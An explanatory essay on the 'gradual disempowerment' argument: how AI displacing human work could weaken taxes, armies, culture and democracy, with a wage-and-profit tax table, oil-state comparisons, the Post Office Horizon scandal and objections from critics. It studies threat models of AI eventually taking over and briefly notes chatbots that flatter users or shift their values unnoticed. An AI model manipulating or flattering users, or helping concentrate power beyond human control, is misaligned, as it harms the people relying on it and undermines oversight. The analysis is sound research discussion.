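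Those growth rates are invented, and human approval may sometimes prevent expensive mistakes. But the more accurate an AI becomes, the more often a person who overrules it will be wrong, so a company's share price might well fall if its board ignored the AI's advice. A government can relieve this pressure by requiring every company to keep people in charge of certain decisions. No one can impose such a rule on rival governments, which would have to agree to it and check that the others complied.

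### A state that no longer lives on wages

Rulers have also needed people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the parliament building. An automated army would refuse such an order only if someone had designed it to.

The effect on taxes is easier to calculate. Suppose a country taxes wages at 35 per cent and profits at 20 per cent, and its national income starts at 100.

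| Stage | National income | Wages | Profits | Tax from wages | Tax from profits | Wages' share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 72% |
| AI produces most of the growth | 200 | 60 | 140 | 21 | 28 | 43% |
| AI does nearly all the work | 400 | 10 | 390 | 3.5 | 78 | 4% |

At the first stage, a school programme that costs 2 and raises everyone's wages by 10 per cent brings in another 2.1 in tax. At the last stage, the same wage rise brings in only 0.35, whereas data centres that raised profits by 10 per cent would bring in 7.8. The government might still fund the schools because voters wanted them, but it would no longer get its money back. A general strike would also put much less financial pressure on the government. A month-long strike that stopped the whole economy would cost today's government about a twelfth of its yearly revenue. At the last stage,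 if the AI systems kept working, the government would lose only 0.3 out of 81.5.

ITIF, an American think tank that opposes taxes on AI use, considers fears for the tax base exaggerated in *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026). It calculates that labour's share of income would have to fall from 57 to 52 per cent in a single year before tax revenue dropped. That may be right, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on revenue dropping. In the example, revenue almost triples while workers become nearly irrelevant to it. ITIF makes a better objection in a companion article (2026), where it expects most displaced workers to find new occupations, as they did after earlier inventions. If they do, the country in the example never reaches the last stage.

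The tax on profits may also be hard to collect. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the lasting surplus from automation goes to whoever owns the AI software, and the owners can easily move it abroad. Ordinary corporate taxes and robot taxes reach almost none of it. In the same model, a country that imports its AI gains little from hosting data centres. It has to tax the profits that companies earn there and send abroad.

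Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, suggest that governments rely first on taxing what people buy. If AI systems later absorb much of the economy's output, governments would have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best rate for that tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent a year. At that rate, AI systems with $10 trillion of capital would pay $400 billion a year. The calculation assumes that the government wants to spend the money on people, an assumption Kulveit and colleagues question.

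*Position* (2026) therefore recommends taxing AI by the token, the unit of text that language models process, before governments lose the incentive to do so. The tax could raise a lot of money, but it would also make governments more dependent on AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss giving people a broad ownership stake in those companies, which would provide income that does not have to pass through the government's budget each year.

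### What oil states show

Some governments already get most of their income from something other than their people's work. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner trace the theory of these "rentier states" to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that a government with enough money from foreign oil buyers can grow without taxing its citizens, and can afford to bribe pressure groups and suppress dissidents. Later scholars summed this up as "no representation without taxation". In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago expects AI to have a similar effect, because powerful people would no longer profit from educating or looking after everyone else.

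The evidence from oil is weaker than the slogan suggests. Many political scientists think oil helps existing dictatorships survive, but Smith and Waldner find the effect is largely limited to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while they were major oil producers, and oil money arguably supported Venezuela's democracy for decades.

Drago's own list of rentier states includes Norway. The Norwegian government's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) puts the state's net cash flow from petroleum at about 664 billion kroner in 2025, or nearly 120,000 kroner per inhabitant. Yet Statistics Norway reports that other taxes came to just over 40 per cent of the mainland economy's output, so the government still depends heavily on people's work. Norway was also a stable democracy long before it found oil. A country with strong courts and free elections might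 survive AI profits equally well.

AI could nevertheless be worse than oil, because oil replaces only tax revenue. A Gulf king still needs soldiers, police officers, doctors and engineers, but AI might eventually do all of their jobs. A government can also demand a share of the revenue before it lets anyone pump its oil. A country without an AI industry could lose its wage taxes and get very little in return, leaving it too poor to buy its citizens' loyalty as the Gulf monarchies do.

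### Culture without the old limits

Beliefs spread when people copy them from one another, but a belief that stopped its followers from working or raising children tended to disappear, because the community that held it could not support itself. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rejects much of Kulveit and colleagues' case but accepts this part. If AI did all the work, a society could hold ruinous beliefs for generations without going hungry. AI systems might also write most of what people read, choose what they see next, and be the friends they discuss it with.

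*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the decline would start with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites as evidence that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but this claim is too confident. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one. After three months, their political attitudes had hardly changed. Three months is short, though, and the result may not apply to chatbots, which can reply to people rather than only select posts.

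*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. But users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so training a chatbot to please users could make the problem worse. The paper also points out that people working with AI assistants will probably compete with people working alone well before AI competes by itself. If the assisted teams win because they are faster, and the assistant has changed what they consider good work without their noticing, the results may drift from what people would have wanted, even though a person still approves them.

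### How one loss can cause another

A company that makes money from AI can spend some of it lobbying for weaker rules. Weaker rules let it replace more workers, who then have less money to give to political campaigns. If people also come to believe that machines decide more fairly than humans, fewer will object when a ministry hands its decisions to AI.

How far this goes depends on how strongly the losses feed one another. If each loss of influence causes a further loss *f* times as large, and *f* is less than 1, then

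total loss = first loss / (1 − f).

Suppose people first lose 5 per cent of their influence, and each loss causes another *f* times as large. If *f* is 0.5, they eventually lose 10 per cent in total, and if it is 0.9, they lose half. If *f* is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured *f*, and it would not stay constant, but much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is about how large *f* is.

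Strong influence in one area can also protect people in another. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people who begin with wealth, votes and control of culture would not use each to defend the others. One of the original paper's authors replied in the comments that the links between these areas could work in either direction. The reply is fair, but it makes disempowerment a possibility rather than the expected result.

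### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 Britain's government-owned Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The independent subpostmasters who ran most of these branches as small businesses soon complained that Horizon showed shortfalls they could not explain.

Some of the faults were simple. In 2015 a branch worker in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash, but the screen did not clear. The worker pressed the key again and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch seemed to be £24,000 short. Staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could also alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

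The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters repay the missing money and prosecuted many of them itself. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports around 1,000 wrongful convictions between 1999 and 2015, while the BBC counts more than 900 people wrongly accused.

The law made these cases very hard to defend. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament abolished that requirement just as Horizon was reaching the branches. Courts then presumed a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. The subpostmasters rarely could, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults.

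A public inquiry led by a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that Post Office managers should have known Horizon could make mistakes, but maintained that it was accurate. The inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes victims ranging from people held liable for small sums to people wrongly imprisoned. At least 59 had considered suicide, and the inquiry saw a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened.

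Correcting the injustice took more than twenty years. The High Court ruled in December 2019 that Horizon's errors could cause false shortfalls, and the Court of Appeal cleared 39 people in April 2021. By early 2024, the courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions. A television drama then made the scandal famous, and in May Parliament passed a law that cleared most of the remaining victims at once. The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* reports more than £1.2 billion in payments to 9,100 people, but STV News' *Post Office Inquiry* says Sir Wyn warned that one group's compensation might not be settled by the end of 2026. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, police were waiting for the inquiry's final report before recommending charges, and the report could not be published before September 2026.

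Horizon is good evidence that an institution can trust a computer over hundreds of people who are telling the truth, and that the law can help it do so. But it isn't an example of gradual disempowerment, because Horizon was an ordinary accounting program, and people decided to believe it, to prosecute and to withhold evidence. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, admitted in a Post Office statement (2025) that "lots of people made choices over two decades". The victims could also sue, vote and appear on television, and this eventually worked.

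An AI system could be harder to challenge than Horizon. Experts could find Horizon's faults by examining its code and error records, but when an AI model wrongly labels someone a thief, there may be no specific fault to find. If an AI system also investigated the complaint and advised the judge, it might repeat the same mistake at each stage.

### What the argument assumes

The full argument holds only if AI replaces people in nearly every role that gives them influence. AI is far from doing so in 2026, and AI systems may still depend on the work of tens of millions of people. But people could lose some of their influence early, for example if an army replaces its soldiers with machines long before robots can repair power stations.

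Those who hold back from using AI must also lose more to their competitors than they gain by avoiding its mistakes. This seems likely in share trading and war, where a slow decision can be very damaging. It is less likely in a local court or a primary school, which has few direct rivals and can keep its human staff as long as taxpayers are willing to pay them.

The loss must also be irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic way of regaining their influence. A passenger who can't fly the plane, for example, has not been permanently disempowered. They point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the goals, the rules or the person in charge.

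Several things could make the loss permanent. People might forget how to do the work, or be unable to switch the systems off without cutting off their own food and electricity. An automated police force could also prevent a revolt. None of these alone rules out recovery, and the argument does not establish that they would all happen together.

### Whether owning the systems would be enough

The main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that people own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, the income they produce goes to the owners of capital, who are human. People could have AI invest their money for them, and governments could tax the rest. The post predicts that wealth will become extremely concentrated, but argues that there is no reason why *everybody* should lose power.

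Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but a person who lives entirely on investments would have nothing left. He also distinguished owning something from controlling it. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Similarly, Meta's other shareholders own most of the company but cannot outvote its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, because he holds a special class of shares that gives him a majority of the votes.

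Another reader objected that British kings did not lose their power gradually or by accident. Charles I was executed after a civil war, and James II was deposed in a revolution. The history supports Kulveit's claim that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is a poor example of people failing to notice a loss of power.

The post's author thinks that if AI is aligned, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The leaders of a few companies and governments would still be giving the orders, and could agree to stop if they saw they were about to lose control. One of the paper's authors replied that some leaders might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power, after which AI would take over. Each leader who made that bargain would put pressure on the others to do the same.

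If a few leaders kept control, most people would still have lost their influence, perhaps permanently. But the outcome would be under human control, because someone could have stopped it and chose not to.

### Whether AI could warn people in time

Aligned AI might prevent gradual disempowerment by telling people what is happening. A voter could ask an assistant which policies would leave them powerless in thirty years, and a president could ask the same about a treaty. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since human leaders are often selfish and incompetent.

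One reply is that good advice is already available and leaders often ignore it. Companies may also find that flattering assistants sell better than honest ones, as the ratings in *Who's in Charge?* suggest. Kulveit raises the more difficult question of whose wishes a government's AI should follow. If it serves the institution, the officials nominally in charge may end up approving whatever it recommends. If it serves the president personally, it could help turn a republic into a dictatorship.

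These are good reasons not to rely on advice alone, but an honest assistant would still be very useful. The subpostmasters often believed they were the only ones with a problem. An assistant that had seen hundreds of similar complaints, and was free to say so, might have exposed Horizon's faults within months.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks scenarios of gradual decline treat people as passive. The scenarios include the ways one loss causes another, but leave out protests, strikes and changes of government. These responses would reduce *f* in the formula above, and strong enough resistance could reverse the losses. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and won limits on the use of AI.

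He also doubts that AI would spread the same way everywhere, since the United States, China and the European Union have very different laws and economies. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. He expects conflict between people who make their living from the AI industry and people who lose out because of it. Fear of powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before such AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity".

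This is the most convincing objection to the idea that people would slide smoothly into powerlessness, though resistance does not always succeed. The British government used troops against the machine-breakers, and the machines stayed in use. The screenwriters had more bargaining power because the studios still needed their scripts. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much, another strike would cost the studios much less.

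The gradual pace is therefore less reassuring than it seems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests dealing with the problems as they appear, when people will understand them better and have more capable AI to help. But people would also have less bargaining power by then. The subpostmasters complained from the beginning, in a democracy with independent courts, and most of them still waited until 2024 for Parliament to clear their names.
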